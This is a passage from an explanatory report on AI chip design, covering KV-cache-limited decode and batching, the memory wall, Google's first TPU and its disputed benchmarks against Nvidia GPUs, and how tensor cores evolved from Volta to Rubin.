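| 1 | 4,096 | 8.5 GB | 2,250 | 2,250 |
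| 32 | 4,096 | 25 GB | 760 | 24,400 |
| 256 | 4,096 | 145 GB | 130 | 33,800 |
| 1 | 131,072 | 25 GB | 760 | 760 |
| 16 | 131,072 | 283 GB | 68 | 1,090 |

With short texts, serving 32 users at once instead of one multiplies total output by 11, and each user still gets text much faster than anyone can read it. Going from 32 users to 256 adds less than 40%, because by then most of the memory traffic is KV cache, which users cannot share. With long texts, batching hardly helps. Sixteen users fill the GPU's memory and together get only 1.4 times as many tokens as one user would alone.

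Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, derives that batching doesn't change the intensity of attention, because adding users multiplies the cache traffic and the attention arithmetic by the same factor. For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits and 128,000 tokens of text, no batch size gets above 11.3 operations per byte. The text length at which the cache overtakes the weights falls as the batch grows, from about 427,000 tokens for one user to 13,400 for 32 users and 1,700 for 256.

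Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips in place at the end of 2025 could together have generated between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second with a model similar to Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese mixture-of-experts model. The fortyfold range comes from differences in text length.

Shrinking the cache helps more when a server runs the same model for many users at once than for one. Singh calculates that storing the cache of Llama 3 70B in 2 bits instead of 16, for texts of 128,000 tokens, would speed up decode by at most 25% for one user but almost fivefold for 32.

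Mixtures of experts need much larger batches, because different tokens use different experts. In DeepSeek-V3, each token goes to 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, plus one that all tokens share. If the choices were random, a batch of 32 tokens would use about 163 of the 256, and each of those would process fewer than two tokens on average. Giving every expert 32 tokens takes a batch of about 1,000. Operators therefore spread the experts over many chips and pool requests from many users, but the connections between the chips can become the bottleneck. Zhao and colleagues calculate that one such arrangement could generate at most 67 tokens per second per user over a standard data-centre network, and about 1,200 over Nvidia's much faster links between GPUs.

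*Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) found that memory limited every product of weights and inputs in decode at the batch sizes tested, which went up to eight. It extrapolates that arithmetic would become the limit at batches of 25 to 49, whereas the roofline figure for the same chip is 214. The extrapolation compares how busy the arithmetic and memory circuits are, which is not quite what the roofline measures. According to the paper, operators rarely use batches of 25 or more because users would wait too long for each token. Singh gives 32 to 256 as the normal range for services that aim for high total output. On either account, memory limits most decode in data centres, though by a much smaller factor than with one user.

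A phone or laptop with a single user can get more than one token from each reading of the weights through speculative decoding. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, as it would process a short prompt. If each check yields three tokens on average, the maximum generation speed triples, less the time spent guessing. A program that runs several tasks at once for the same user can also batch them. These methods may give a device a batch of three or five, far fewer than the dozens or hundreds that a data centre can collect.

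### Arithmetic has outgrown bandwidth

Engineers noticed the imbalance long before language models. William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" in 1995 for the point at which faster processors stop helping because memory can't keep up. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, tested the prediction on two decades of server hardware:

| | Growth every two years | Growth over 20 years |
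|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic | 3.0× | 60,000× |
| DRAM bandwidth | 1.6× | 100× |
| Bandwidth between chips | 1.4× | 30× |

Narrower number formats can inflate comparisons like this, because a chip can fit more multipliers if each handles fewer bits. Ma and Patterson avoid this problem by comparing only 64-bit arithmetic. Between 2012 and 2022, its speed on Nvidia's GPUs grew 80-fold while memory bandwidth grew 17-fold, so the ridge point rose almost fivefold. They expect the gap between arithmetic speed and bandwidth to keep growing.

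For Nvidia's last three generations, that depends on the format. The ridge points below follow from the specifications that Singh lists for the H100 and B200 and from Nvidia's for Rubin:

| | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 8.0 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Ridge point, 16-bit | 295 | 281 | 208 |
| Ridge point, 8-bit | 591 | 563 | 911 |

From Nvidia's H100 to Rubin, memory bandwidth grew 5.7-fold, while 16-bit arithmetic throughput grew 4-fold and 8-bit throughput 8.8-fold. Nvidia put most of its new arithmetic capacity into narrow formats, and arithmetic outpaced bandwidth only in those formats. Models that still calculate in 16 bits have slightly more bandwidth per operation than they had on the H100.

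Bandwidth is harder to increase than arithmetic partly because the multipliers fill the area of a chip, while the connections to HBM run along its edge, and the area grows faster than the edge. Each HBM stack had 1,024 data pins from 2013 until HBM4 doubled the number in 2026. Most of the 16-fold increase in bandwidth per stack over that period came from sending bits faster through each pin. Attaching more stacks also increases bandwidth, but Ma and Patterson report that HBM became more expensive per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary DRAM became cheaper.

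Epoch AI estimates that all AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million TB/s, and that this total is growing about fourfold a year because companies are buying so many chips. The added bandwidth lets data centres serve more people, but it doesn't raise any one chip's maximum decode speed.

### Proposals for inference memory

Ma and Patterson, both of Google, consider the usual data-centre processor a poor match for decode. It is as large as manufacturing allows and has a great deal of arithmetic capacity, and its links to other chips are designed more for high bandwidth than for low latency. They recommend four lines of research, none of which they have tested at scale.

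The first is high-bandwidth flash, a stack of the memory used for permanent storage. By their rough estimates, one stack could hold 512 GB, about ten times as much as an HBM4 stack, and deliver data just as fast. But flash wears out with repeated writing, and each read takes microseconds and returns at least 4,096 bytes. It could therefore hold weights, which don't change during inference, or a large library of documents. The KV cache, which changes with every token, would have to stay in DRAM.

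Another option is to move some of the processing closer to the memory. Small processors on the memory chip could get 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt, but software would have to cut the model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely exchange data. Processors on a separate chip next to the memory would get only 2 to 5 times the usual bandwidth per watt, but could work with pieces of 16 to 32 GB. Ma and Patterson prefer the separate chip for data centres.

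A related proposal is to stack memory and processor vertically, so that connections can cover the whole face of the chip instead of just its edge. Putting processors in the bottom layer of an HBM stack would leave the bandwidth unchanged but cut the power for moving data by a factor of two to three, and a custom design could also raise the bandwidth. Stacked chips are hard to cool, but decode needs so little arithmetic that the processor could run at a low clock speed and produce less heat.

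Ma and Patterson's last proposal is to reduce delay in the network between chips. A large model occupies many chips, which exchange small messages for every token, so the delay of each message matters more than the number of bytes the network can carry per second. They suggest connecting the chips so that messages take fewer steps, and using switches that add up partial results on the way.

They are sceptical of relying on SRAM alone. Groq and another American company, Cerebras, both tried it and later had to add external DRAM as models outgrew their chips. Google's own TPU 8i, announced a few months after their paper, combines the two, with 288 GB of HBM and 384 MB of SRAM. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) explain in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that it has three times as much SRAM as its predecessor so that more of the KV cache can stay on the chip. With a cache as compact as DeepSeek-V3's,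 384 MB holds about 5,500 tokens per chip, so longer texts have to be spread over many chips or read partly from HBM.

The best choice may be different for phones, where Ma and Patterson think processors on the memory chip itself could work. A phone runs a smaller model with shorter texts for one user, so the model is easier to cut into small pieces, and the processors do less arithmetic and produce less heat.

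## Why did Google build its own chip, and what did it measure?

Google built its first TPU because its engineers expected speech recognition to need more computing than the company had. They had discussed special hardware since 2006, but the few programs that could have used it ran on the spare capacity of ordinary servers at almost no extra cost. In 2013 they estimated that Google would have to double the computing capacity of its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day and neural networks recognised the speech. In Gartenberg's *TPU transformation* (2024), Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describes this estimate as "back-of-the-napkin math" for hundreds of millions of users.

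Google started an urgent project to make an inference chip with ten times the performance of a GPU for the same cost, and bought GPUs for training. The team first tried FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can rewire after manufacture, but dropped them because they were too slow to compete with GPUs. It then took 15 months to design, check, build and deploy a custom chip, which entered service in 2015. The team had expected to build fewer than 10,000, according to Gartenberg, but built more than 100,000.

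*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip and compares it with the CPUs and GPUs in Google's data centres. All but one of the researchers had worked on the TPU, so Google was testing its own product. But they measured production programs on working servers, which is much more informative than a peak rating.

### Inside the first TPU

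The chip sits on a card that plugs into a server, and the server's CPU sends it instructions. Its main part is a systolic array of 256 by 256 cells, each of which does one 8-bit MAC per clock tick. At 700 MHz, with two operations per MAC, the peak speed is

$$256 \times 256 \times 2 \times 700{,}000{,}000 \approx 92 \text{ trillion operations per second}$$

or 92 TOPS. If either the weights or the inputs have 16 bits, the speed halves, and if both do, it falls to a quarter.

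The weights come from 8 GiB of DRAM on the card (a GiB is about 1.07 billion bytes, and a MiB about 1.05 million). They arrive in tiles of 256 by 256, and a queue on the chip holds up to four tiles. The array keeps one tile in place while the next loads. The Unified Buffer, a 24 MiB block of SRAM, feeds the array one list of 256 inputs per tick. The sums collect in 4 MiB of memory called accumulators. Another unit then applies the layer's non-linear function and writes the results back to the Unified Buffer, where they become the next layer's inputs. Most models can run from start to finish without sending intermediate results to DRAM.

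The engineers chose the number of accumulators to suit the slow DRAM. At 34 GB/s, reading one tile takes 1.9 microseconds, or about 1,350 clock ticks. The array therefore needs about 1,350 inputs per tile to stay busy until the next tile arrives. The engineers rounded this up to 2,048, then doubled it to 4,096 so that the chip could empty one half of the accumulators while filling the other. Each accumulator holds 256 sums of 32 bits.

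The TPU has only about a dozen instructions. The five main ones are for reading inputs from the server's memory, reading weights, multiplying, applying the non-linear function, and writing the results back to the server. A multiply instruction is 12 bytes long and, with 1,000 inputs, triggers 65.5 million MACs, so handling the instruction uses negligible energy compared with doing the arithmetic.

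Control circuits take up 2% of the chip, compared with about a quarter for the matrix unit and almost a third for the Unified Buffer. The TPU has no caches, does not reorder instructions and does not switch between tasks. Caches, reordering and task switching make a CPU faster on average, but they make the time for any one request harder to predict. The engineers also left out support for sparse matrices because they had no time to design it.

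### Six programs and three chips

Jouppi and colleagues tested six applications that represented 95% of the TPU's work in July 2016. Two were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), two were LSTMs and two were convolutional networks (CNNs). MLPs, which are stacks of ordinary layers, accounted for 61% of use, LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, for 29%, and CNNs for 5%. The six applications included RankBrain, which helped to rank search results; part of Google Translate; and AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The models had between 5 million and 100 million weights, and none was a transformer. Transformers made up 74% of the work on Google's training TPUs in 2026, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026).

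The comparison chips were Intel's 18-core Haswell CPU and Nvidia's K80 GPU. A K80 card carries two dies (separate pieces of silicon), and most of the results are per die:

| | Haswell CPU | K80 GPU, one die | TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 22 nm | 28 nm | 28 nm |
| Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | 1.3, floating point | 2.8, floating point | 92, 8-bit |
| Memory bandwidth | 51 GB/s | 160 GB/s | 34 GB/s |
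| Memory on the chip | 51 MiB | 8 MiB | 28 MiB |
| Measured power when busy | 145 W | 98 W | 40 W |

The TPU had 33 times the GPU's peak speed but about a fifth of its memory bandwidth.

Most of the applications served people who were waiting for an answer. For the first MLP, the developers required 99% of requests to finish within 7 milliseconds. Because larger batches take longer, the CPU and GPU could process only 16 requests at a time within about 7 milliseconds, while the TPU could process 200:

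| | Requests per second at about 7 ms | Highest rate measured without the limit | Share of that rate kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 5,482 | 13,194 | 42% |
| GPU | 13,461 | 36,465 | 37% |
| TPU | 225,000 | 280,000 | 80% |

On these figures, the TPU was 16.7 times as fast as the GPU with the time limit and 7.7 times as fast without it, so more than half of its lead on this program came from the limit. The gap would have been smaller for a job with nobody waiting for the result, such as sorting stored photos overnight.

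### How much faster was it?

The table shows how fast the TPU ran each application, including the time the server's CPU spent exchanging data with it:

| Application | Speed relative to the CPU | Speed relative to the GPU | TOPS achieved, out of 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 41.0 | 16.7 | 12.3 |
| MLP1 | 18.5 | 60.0 | 9.7 |
| LSTM0 | 3.5 | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| LSTM1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| CNN0 | 40.3 | 25.4 | 86.0 |
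| CNN1 | 71.0 | 26.3 | 14.1 |
| Geometric mean | 14.5 | 13.2 | |
| Mean weighted by actual use | 29.2 | 15.3 | |

The geometric mean (the sixth root of the product of the six ratios) weights all six applications equally. The weighted mean gives more weight to those Google ran most, chiefly the MLPs, so it better reflects what Google gained. Neither mean is a reliable guide to the speedup on a particular program. For example, the TPU was no faster than the GPU on LSTM1.

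The K80 also did badly, averaging only 1.1 times the CPU's speed (geometric mean), with less than half the CPU's speed on two of the applications. It relied on running many calculations at once, but the response-time limits kept its batches small.

### Performance per watt

Jouppi (2017) announced in *Quantifying the performance of the TPU, our first machine learning chip* that the TPU was 15 to 30 times as fast as contemporary GPUs and CPUs, with 30 to 80 times the performance per watt. In each pair, the lower number is the comparison with the GPU and the higher number is the comparison with the CPU.

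The energy figures also leave out the server that the TPU plugs into. Jouppi and colleagues calculated performance per watt both with and without the host server's power. The first number in each cell uses the geometric mean of the speeds, and the second uses the weighted mean:

| | Including the host server | Excluding the host server |
|---|---|---|
| GPU compared with CPU | 1.2–2.1 | 1.7–2.9 |
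| TPU compared with CPU | 17–34 | 41–83 |
| TPU compared with GPU | 14–16 | 25–29 |

The 30 and 80 are the 29 and 83 in the right-hand column, rounded. The TPU's advantage per watt depends heavily on whether the host's power is counted. A server with four TPUs does 4 × 29.2 units of work, against 2 for a server with two CPUs, or 58 times as much. The TPU server is rated at 861 watts and the CPU server at 504, so the TPU server does 34 times as much work per watt. Subtracting the host's 504 watts leaves 357 for the TPUs, which raises the ratio to about 83.

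The right-hand column shows what adding TPUs to an existing server achieves, and Google used it to justify making the chip. But a TPU can't run without a host, so the left-hand column better reflects the electricity needed for the whole job.

These ratios use power ratings, which determine how much electricity and cooling a data centre must provide. The TPU's advantage was larger with measured power, at least on CNN0. A server with four TPUs ran it 80 times as fast as the same server without them, while using less than 20% more power. That is at least 67 times the work per watt with the host included, compared with 47 times using the power ratings.

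### Waiting for weights

On average, only 23% of the array's capacity did useful work. This figure overstates typical use because it weights the six applications equally, and CNN0 reached 78%. The MLPs and LSTMs, which made up 90% of actual use, reached between 6% and 13%.

All four were short of memory bandwidth. Jouppi and colleagues put the ridge points at 1,350 for the TPU, 13 for the CPU and 9 for the GPU, counting a MAC as one operation. By the two-operation convention, the figures are:

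| | Operations per byte of weights |
|---|---|
| Ridge point, TPU | 2,700 |
| Ridge point, CPU | 26 |
| Ridge point, GPU | 18 |
| MLP0 | 400 |
| MLP1 | 336 |
| LSTM0 | 128 |
| LSTM1 | 192 |
| CNN0 | 5,776 |
| CNN1 | 3,500 |

MLP0 ran in batches of 200, so the array spent 200 clock cycles on each tile of weights. The next tile took 1,350 cycles to arrive, so the array could be busy at most 15% of the time. The chip's counters recorded 12.7%. A batch of 1,350 would have kept the array busy, but users would have had to wait too long.

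CNN1 reached only 14.1 TOPS, even though its operational intensity was high enough for a much faster rate. Some of its layers were too narrow to fill the array, so about half the cells held no useful weights even when the array was working. The chip also spent about 35% of its time waiting for weights to load for four fully connected layers, which reused each weight far less than the convolutional layers did. Larger batches for those four layers would have helped, but the developers' program already ran 71 times as fast as on the CPU, and the engineers were unsure whether anyone would make the change.

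Jouppi and colleagues also built a performance model of the chip, whose results differed from the hardware counters by 8% on average, and used it to test other designs. A 50% faster clock made almost no difference to performance. Replacing the DRAM with the graphics memory used in the K80 would have raised the bandwidth more than fivefold and made the TPU 3.2 times as fast on average, weighted by use and counting communication with the host. The change would have added about 10 watts per chip. The speedup is a projection, but Google's next TPU had much faster memory, HBM at 700 GB/s.

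A larger array made the average slightly worse. LSTM1 uses matrices of 600 by 600, which don't fit neatly into either size:

| | 256 by 256 array | 512 by 512 array |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles needed | 9 | 4 |
| Time per tile | 2 µs | 8 µs |
| Total time | 18 µs | 32 µs |
| Share of cells holding a real weight | 61% | 34% |

The larger array has four times as many multipliers, but it takes nearly twice as long because the memory has to deliver more padding. This result depends on the slow DRAM and on the models of 2016. Google reduced the arrays in its later TPUs to 128 by 128 at first, but by 2025 it had returned to 256 by 256, with much faster memory.

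### Power at part load

The first TPU used nearly as much power when it had little to do as when it was busy. Jouppi and colleagues measured power at different loads:

| Power at 10% load, as a share of power at full load | CNN0 | LSTM1 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | 56% | 47% |
| GPU | 66% | 78% |
| TPU | 88% | 94% |

At 10% load on CNN0, each request took 8.8 times as much energy on the TPU as at full load, because the 15-month schedule left no time for many of the usual power-saving features. Servers are rarely fully busy, so this raises the electricity bill.

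A fast chip also needs much more work than a slow one to reach full load. On CNN0, a TPU could do the work of 40 Haswell dies, so it would use about 2.5% of its capacity to match one. It would still draw at least its idle power of 28 watts, compared with the CPU's 145. At full load, the TPU does about 146 times as much work per joule as the CPU, counting only the chips. With just one CPU's worth of work, it does four or five times as much per joule. The large energy savings therefore depend on collecting enough requests to keep the chip busy, which Google could do because it had many users.

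### Was the K80 a fair comparison?

Within days, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, objected that the K80's design dated from 2009 and "was never specifically optimized" for deep learning (Tyson, 2017, *Nvidia responds to Google TPU benchmarking comparison*). Nvidia's newer P40 could calculate with 8-bit numbers, as the TPU did, and Huang put it at 26 times the K80's speed. Google had put the TPU at 13 times the K80's speed, so Nvidia concluded that the P40 was twice as fast as the TPU.

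That conclusion combines results from two different tests. The Next Platform's *Does Google's TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?* reports that Nvidia used GoogLeNet, a convolutional network for recognising images, whereas the figure of 13 is Google's average over six applications of three kinds. On Google's two convolutional networks, the TPU was 25 and 26 times as fast as the K80. Comparing only convolutional networks would put the P40 and the TPU about level, but even this is rough because nobody published results for the same program on both chips.

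The P40 also used more power. Nvidia rated it at 47 TOPS and up to 250 watts in its *Tesla P40 Product Brief*, while the TPU was rated at 92 TOPS and 75 watts. If the P40 really was twice as fast, the TPU still did about 1.7 times as much work per rated watt. If the two were equally fast, it did 3.3 times as much. The P40 was also made with a newer manufacturing process, 16 nanometres instead of 28, which by itself roughly doubled performance per watt, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Pits Tesla P40 Inference GPU Against Google's TPU*.

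Google's engineers defended comparing the TPU with Nvidia's K80 in *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Nvidia had announced the K80 six months before the TPU entered service, and both chips used a 28-nanometre process. Nvidia did not unveil the newer P40 until September 2016 (HPCwire, 2016), and new GPUs took between 5 and 25 months to reach cloud data centres after being announced. The P40 also lacked the error checking on internal memory that Google required, so Google could not deploy it or run its production programs on it. The engineers argued that a test with a newer GPU should also have included an improved TPU.

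Google makes a convincing case that it was right to build the chip, because the K80 was what it could buy at the time. Its results are much weaker evidence that custom chips are inherently 29 times as efficient as GPUs. The K80 had to use 32-bit numbers, while the TPU used 8-bit ones, and Nvidia removed that handicap in its next inference chips while keeping them programmable. Rough figures for the P40 suggest that most of the TPU's lead in speed disappeared within two years, and its lead in efficiency shrank to a small multiple.

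Google has kept to its rule of comparing chips from the same period. *TPU v4* (2023) compares a later TPU with Nvidia's A100 instead of the newer H100, because the TPU and the A100 both entered service in 2020. The rule is reasonable, but Google publishes years after deployment, so its papers compare TPUs with chips that Nvidia has already replaced.

Jouppi and colleagues had also switched off the K80's Boost mode, which raises its clock speed, because a server with eight dies would have needed more power and cooling with it on. When they tested Boost mode on LSTM1, the K80 ran 1.4 times as fast but used 1.3 times the power, so performance per watt rose by only about 10%.

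The CPU comparison had a bigger weakness, which drew less attention. The Haswell could calculate with 8-bit numbers, but all of its published results used floating point. Using its 8-bit instructions well took so much work that the engineers did it for only one network. That network ran about 3.5 times as fast, but they left the result out to avoid a single exception. If all six networks had gained as much, the TPU's advantage over the CPU in performance per watt would have fallen from 41–83 times to 12–24 times, and the headline figure of 80 would have been 24. The CPU would also have been more efficient than the K80.

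None of these comparisons shows whether Google met its original goal of ten times the performance for the same cost. Google keeps its chip prices secret and uses power as a stand-in for cost. Ian Buck of Nvidia told The Next Platform that a given amount of performance should cost far less on a GPU, but he had no TPU price to compare. The Next Platform estimated that a P40 sold for about $4,700. The cost of a TPU depends heavily on how many Google made. Every $100 million of development cost adds $1,000 to each chip if it is spread over 100,000 chips. It would have added $10,000, about twice the price of a P40, if Google had made only the 10,000 it first expected to need.

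## How did graphics processors become matrix machines?

Graphics chips ran neural networks for years before they had dedicated circuits for multiplying matrices. To draw a 3D scene, a chip does the same few multiplications and additions for millions of vertices and pixels, and most of these calculations don't depend on each other. GPUs therefore had many small multipliers working in parallel and fast memory to supply them with data. Computing a layer of a neural network is similar, because each output is a separate weighted sum.

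### Neural networks on graphics cards

GPUs were hard to program at first because researchers had to express their calculations as drawing commands. Nvidia removed that need in 2007 by releasing CUDA, which let them write GPU programs in a version of the C language. *GPU Parallel Computing Architecture and CUDA Programming Model* (Nickolls, 2007) presented CUDA for chips that did 50 to 200 billion floating-point operations per second and were already in laptops and desktops.

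A CUDA program describes the work of one thread, and the GPU runs thousands of copies of it on different data. Threads are grouped into blocks, and each block runs on one core of the GPU, where its threads share a small, fast memory. The same program can run on a GPU with few cores or many. Nvidia's engineers, writing in ACM Queue, compared this to the way 3D graphics programs adapt to different cards.

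In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) tested how much this helped neural networks. Their card, Nvidia's GTX 280, had 30 cores with eight arithmetic units each. It could read its 1 GB of memory at 100 GB/s if neighbouring threads accessed neighbouring numbers. Copying data from the computer's main memory was much slower, so they kept all the weights on the card.

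The GPU trained fully connected networks 12 to 72 times as fast as a dual-core CPU running a well-optimised matrix library. Training a network with 45 million weights on a million examples took 29 minutes on the GPU and more than a day on the CPU. The GPU was only about 10 times as fast on a network that used many small matrices instead of a few large ones.

The 72-fold gap probably overstates the difference between the chips. Each example needs about five matrix products, or 450 million operations, so the GPU did about 260 billion operations per second. The CPU did at most 5 billion, though a desktop processor at that clock speed could in principle do about 50 billion. Even so, the GPU finished in a day what had taken weeks, which made much larger experiments practical.

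### AlexNet

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto convinced most researchers with the results of a network later known as AlexNet. They entered it in the ImageNet competition, where programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The right category was missing from AlexNet's top five predictions for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

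AlexNet had 60 million weights, and training it on 1.2 million images took five to six days on two GTX 580 cards, which Nvidia sold for video games. According to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the network's size was limited mainly by the cards' memory and by how long the team was willing to wait. Each card had 3 GB. The weights took up only 240 MB at 32 bits each, but training also had to store intermediate results for 128 images at a time. The team put half of the network on each card, and the cards exchanged data only at certain layers. Compared with a half-size network on one card, this reduced how often the correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses by 1.2 percentage points.

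In the same year, Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores in 1,000 machines to train a network with over a billion weights in a few days. That network was far larger than AlexNet, but few laboratories could afford so many machines, while almost any could buy the two graphics cards used to train AlexNet. The Toronto team also published its code, *cuda-convnet*, so anyone who wanted to build directly on AlexNet needed an Nvidia GPU of the same generation as the team's own cards.

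### The tensor core

Nvidia added matrix units to its GPUs in 2017 with the V100, the first chip of its Volta generation. Each of these tensor cores multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices of 16-bit numbers on every clock tick and adds the result to a third matrix, which takes 64 MACs. The V100 has 80 cores, and each contains eight tensor cores alongside 64 ordinary 32-bit multipliers. At 1.53 GHz, the peak rates are:

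| V100 | MACs per core per tick | Whole chip (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor cores, 16-bit inputs | 512 | 125 |
| Ordinary units, 32-bit | 64 | 15.7 |

The eightfold difference comes partly from the tensor cores' narrower inputs. The ordinary units can also process 16-bit numbers at twice their 32-bit rate, so the tensor cores are about four times as fast when both use 16-bit inputs.

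A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, called warps, which carry out the same instruction together. For a matrix instruction, the warp's threads pool their registers to hold the matrices. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (Jarmusch, Graddon and Chandrasekaran, 2025) describes one instruction that multiplies a 16-by-32 matrix by a 32-by-8 matrix. With 8-bit inputs, each thread holds 24 of the 768 input numbers and four of the 128 results. The instruction does 4,096 multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), which would otherwise take 128 separate multiply-add instructions in each of the 32 threads.

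### Cutting a large product into tiles

A matrix instruction handles only a small block, so software has to split large products into tiles and move the data. Suppose a GPU has to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers:

1. The software divides the result into 1,024 tiles of 128 by 128 and assigns each tile to a block of threads on one core.
2. The block copies 128 rows by 64 columns of the first matrix and 64 rows by 128 columns of the second from the GPU's main memory into shared memory. Together they take up 32 KB.
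3. Each warp copies smaller pieces from shared memory into its registers and runs matrix instructions on them. The running sums for the tile stay in registers, where they take up 64 KB.
4. The block moves on to the next 64 columns of the first matrix and the next 64 rows of the second. After 64 rounds the tile is complete, and the block writes it to main memory.

If the chip read a full row and column from main memory for every result, it would read 275 GB. With tiles, it uses each number in shared memory for 128 results, so the total falls to 2.1 GB. The V100 reads about 900 GB per second, so the reads would take 305 milliseconds without tiles and 2.4 milliseconds with them. The arithmetic takes only 1.1 milliseconds at the peak rate, so memory would still be the limit without another cache, shared by all the cores, which handles many of the repeated reads.

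Tiles of 256 by 256 would halve the traffic again, but their running sums would fill all 256 KB of a V100 core's register space. Much of the later development of tensor cores went into making room for larger tiles and moving data without interrupting the arithmetic.

### From Volta to Rubin

The table compares one core of three generations. The Hopper and Blackwell figures come from Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*:

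| | Volta (2017) | Hopper (2022) | Blackwell (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threads that issue one matrix instruction | 32 | 128 | 1 |
| Typical result tile of one instruction | 16 × 16 | 64 × 128 | 128 × 128 |
| Where the running sums stay | registers | registers | tensor memory |
| 16-bit matrix operations per tick | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Exponentials per tick | 16 | 16 | 16 |

On Volta, threads copied data from main memory to shared memory through the same registers that held the running sums. Nvidia's next data-centre generation, Ampere, could copy data directly into shared memory while the threads did other work. Hopper added a copying unit that moves a whole tile with a single instruction. Programmers can now assign some warps only to start copies and others only to calculate, so the next tiles arrive while the tensor cores work on the current ones.

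Hopper still kept the running sums in registers. When 128 threads share a tile of 128 by 128 sums, each thread needs 128 registers for them, half the maximum. Blackwell moved the sums to tensor memory, a separate 256 KB store in each core that can hold four such tiles. The tensor cores write their results there directly, and the threads can do other work until they need those results. Two neighbouring Blackwell cores can also compute one matrix product together. Each loads only half of the second matrix into its shared memory, and the hardware combines the halves.

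The speed of exponentials, in the last row of the table, did not change for three generations, and on Blackwell it began to limit attention. For every pair of tokens, attention needs one exponential for the softmax and, with 128 numbers per head, 512 matrix operations. A Hopper core takes an eighth of a clock tick for the matrix operations and a sixteenth for the exponential. On Blackwell, both take a sixteenth. Doubling the speed of the tensor cores again would therefore not speed up attention unless exponentials also became faster.

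Zadouri and colleagues, who include an Nvidia engineer, worked around this in software. Their program calculates some exponentials with a polynomial on the ordinary multipliers, and runs the softmax of one tile while the tensor cores multiply another. On a B200 it reached 1,613 trillion operations per second, 71% of the chip's rated speed. It was up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's library and up to 2.7 times as fast as a version in Triton, a simpler language for writing GPU programs.

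Nvidia then sped up exponentials in hardware. *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026) reports that Blackwell Ultra, a revised Blackwell, doubled the rate of exponentials for the key attention instructions. According to Nvidia, Rubin does twice as many 32-bit exponentials per tick as the original Blackwell, four times as many 16-bit ones, and twice as many matrix operations. The matrix doubling seems to apply only to narrow number formats, because Rubin's 16-bit matrix rating per core is 18% above the B200's.

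### What outside measurements found

Nvidia publishes peak rates but says little about how long individual instructions take. Researchers therefore use microbenchmarks, small programs that repeat one kind of operation many times. In *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025) compared the B200 with the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100. They wrote their tests in Nvidia's low-level instruction language and checked which machine instructions the tests compiled to. They measured delay by making each matrix instruction depend on the previous result, and throughput by running many independent instructions.

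The throughput results for 16-bit matrices don't all make sense:

| | Measured (trillion operations per second) | Nvidia's rating | Share of rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 1,930 | 2,250 | 86% |
| H200 | 1,515 | about 990 | about 153% |

The B200 result is plausible, although the paper reports it as 96.5% of a lower peak of its own. Another of the paper's tables gives half the speed for the same format. The H200 result is impossible for ordinary dense matrices. The paper's conclusion that Blackwell's tensor cores are 1.27 times as fast as Hopper's is therefore unreliable. Nvidia's ratings imply a factor of about 2.3.

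Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran measured a delay of 32 to 128 ticks for a matrix instruction on Hopper, depending on tile size, but only about 11 ticks on Blackwell at every size. The Blackwell figure is more likely the time it takes to hand the instruction to the tensor core, which then works on its own, than the time it takes to finish the calculation. At 8,192 operations per tick, a Blackwell core needs 64 ticks just for the arithmetic of a 128-by-128 tile with 16 products per result.

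Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran measured a memory bandwidth of 4.14 TB/s on the B200, about half of the rated 8 TB/s. *TileBench* (2026) measured 6.54 TB/s on another B200, or 82% of the rating, so the lower figure is probably due more to the test than to the chip. The B200 consists of two dies, and Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran say their experiments mainly used one.

Their tests of complete programs are more useful to a buyer. The B200 trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, 1.85 times as fast as the H200. It trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights 1.55 times as fast and processed 32% more tokens per joule. But the B200 processed 14,363 tokens per second on the language model. At six operations per weight per token, that is 112 trillion operations per second, only 5% of its 16-bit rating. Something other than the tensor cores limited this run, and better software might widen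 or narrow the B200's lead.

Jarmusch, Graddon and Chandrasekaran had earlier compared an H100 with the RTX 5080, a Blackwell card for home computers. They multiplied 8-bit matrices of different sizes with Nvidia's own library. The speeds below correct the paper's units, which make them 1,000 times too small:

| Side of the square matrices | H100 (trillion operations per second) | RTX 5080 |
|---|---|---|
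| 1,024 | 239 | 134 |
| 8,192 | 887 | 233 |

Nvidia rates this version of the H100 at about 1,513 trillion, so it reached 59% of that rate with the large matrices and 16% with the small ones. Small matrices slow the H100 more than the RTX 5080 because they leave more of its cores idle. The study's energy comparison is less convincing, because it recorded about 60 watts for the H100, a card with a 350-watt limit, which suggests the readings included a lot of idle time.

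### How specialised is the GPU now?

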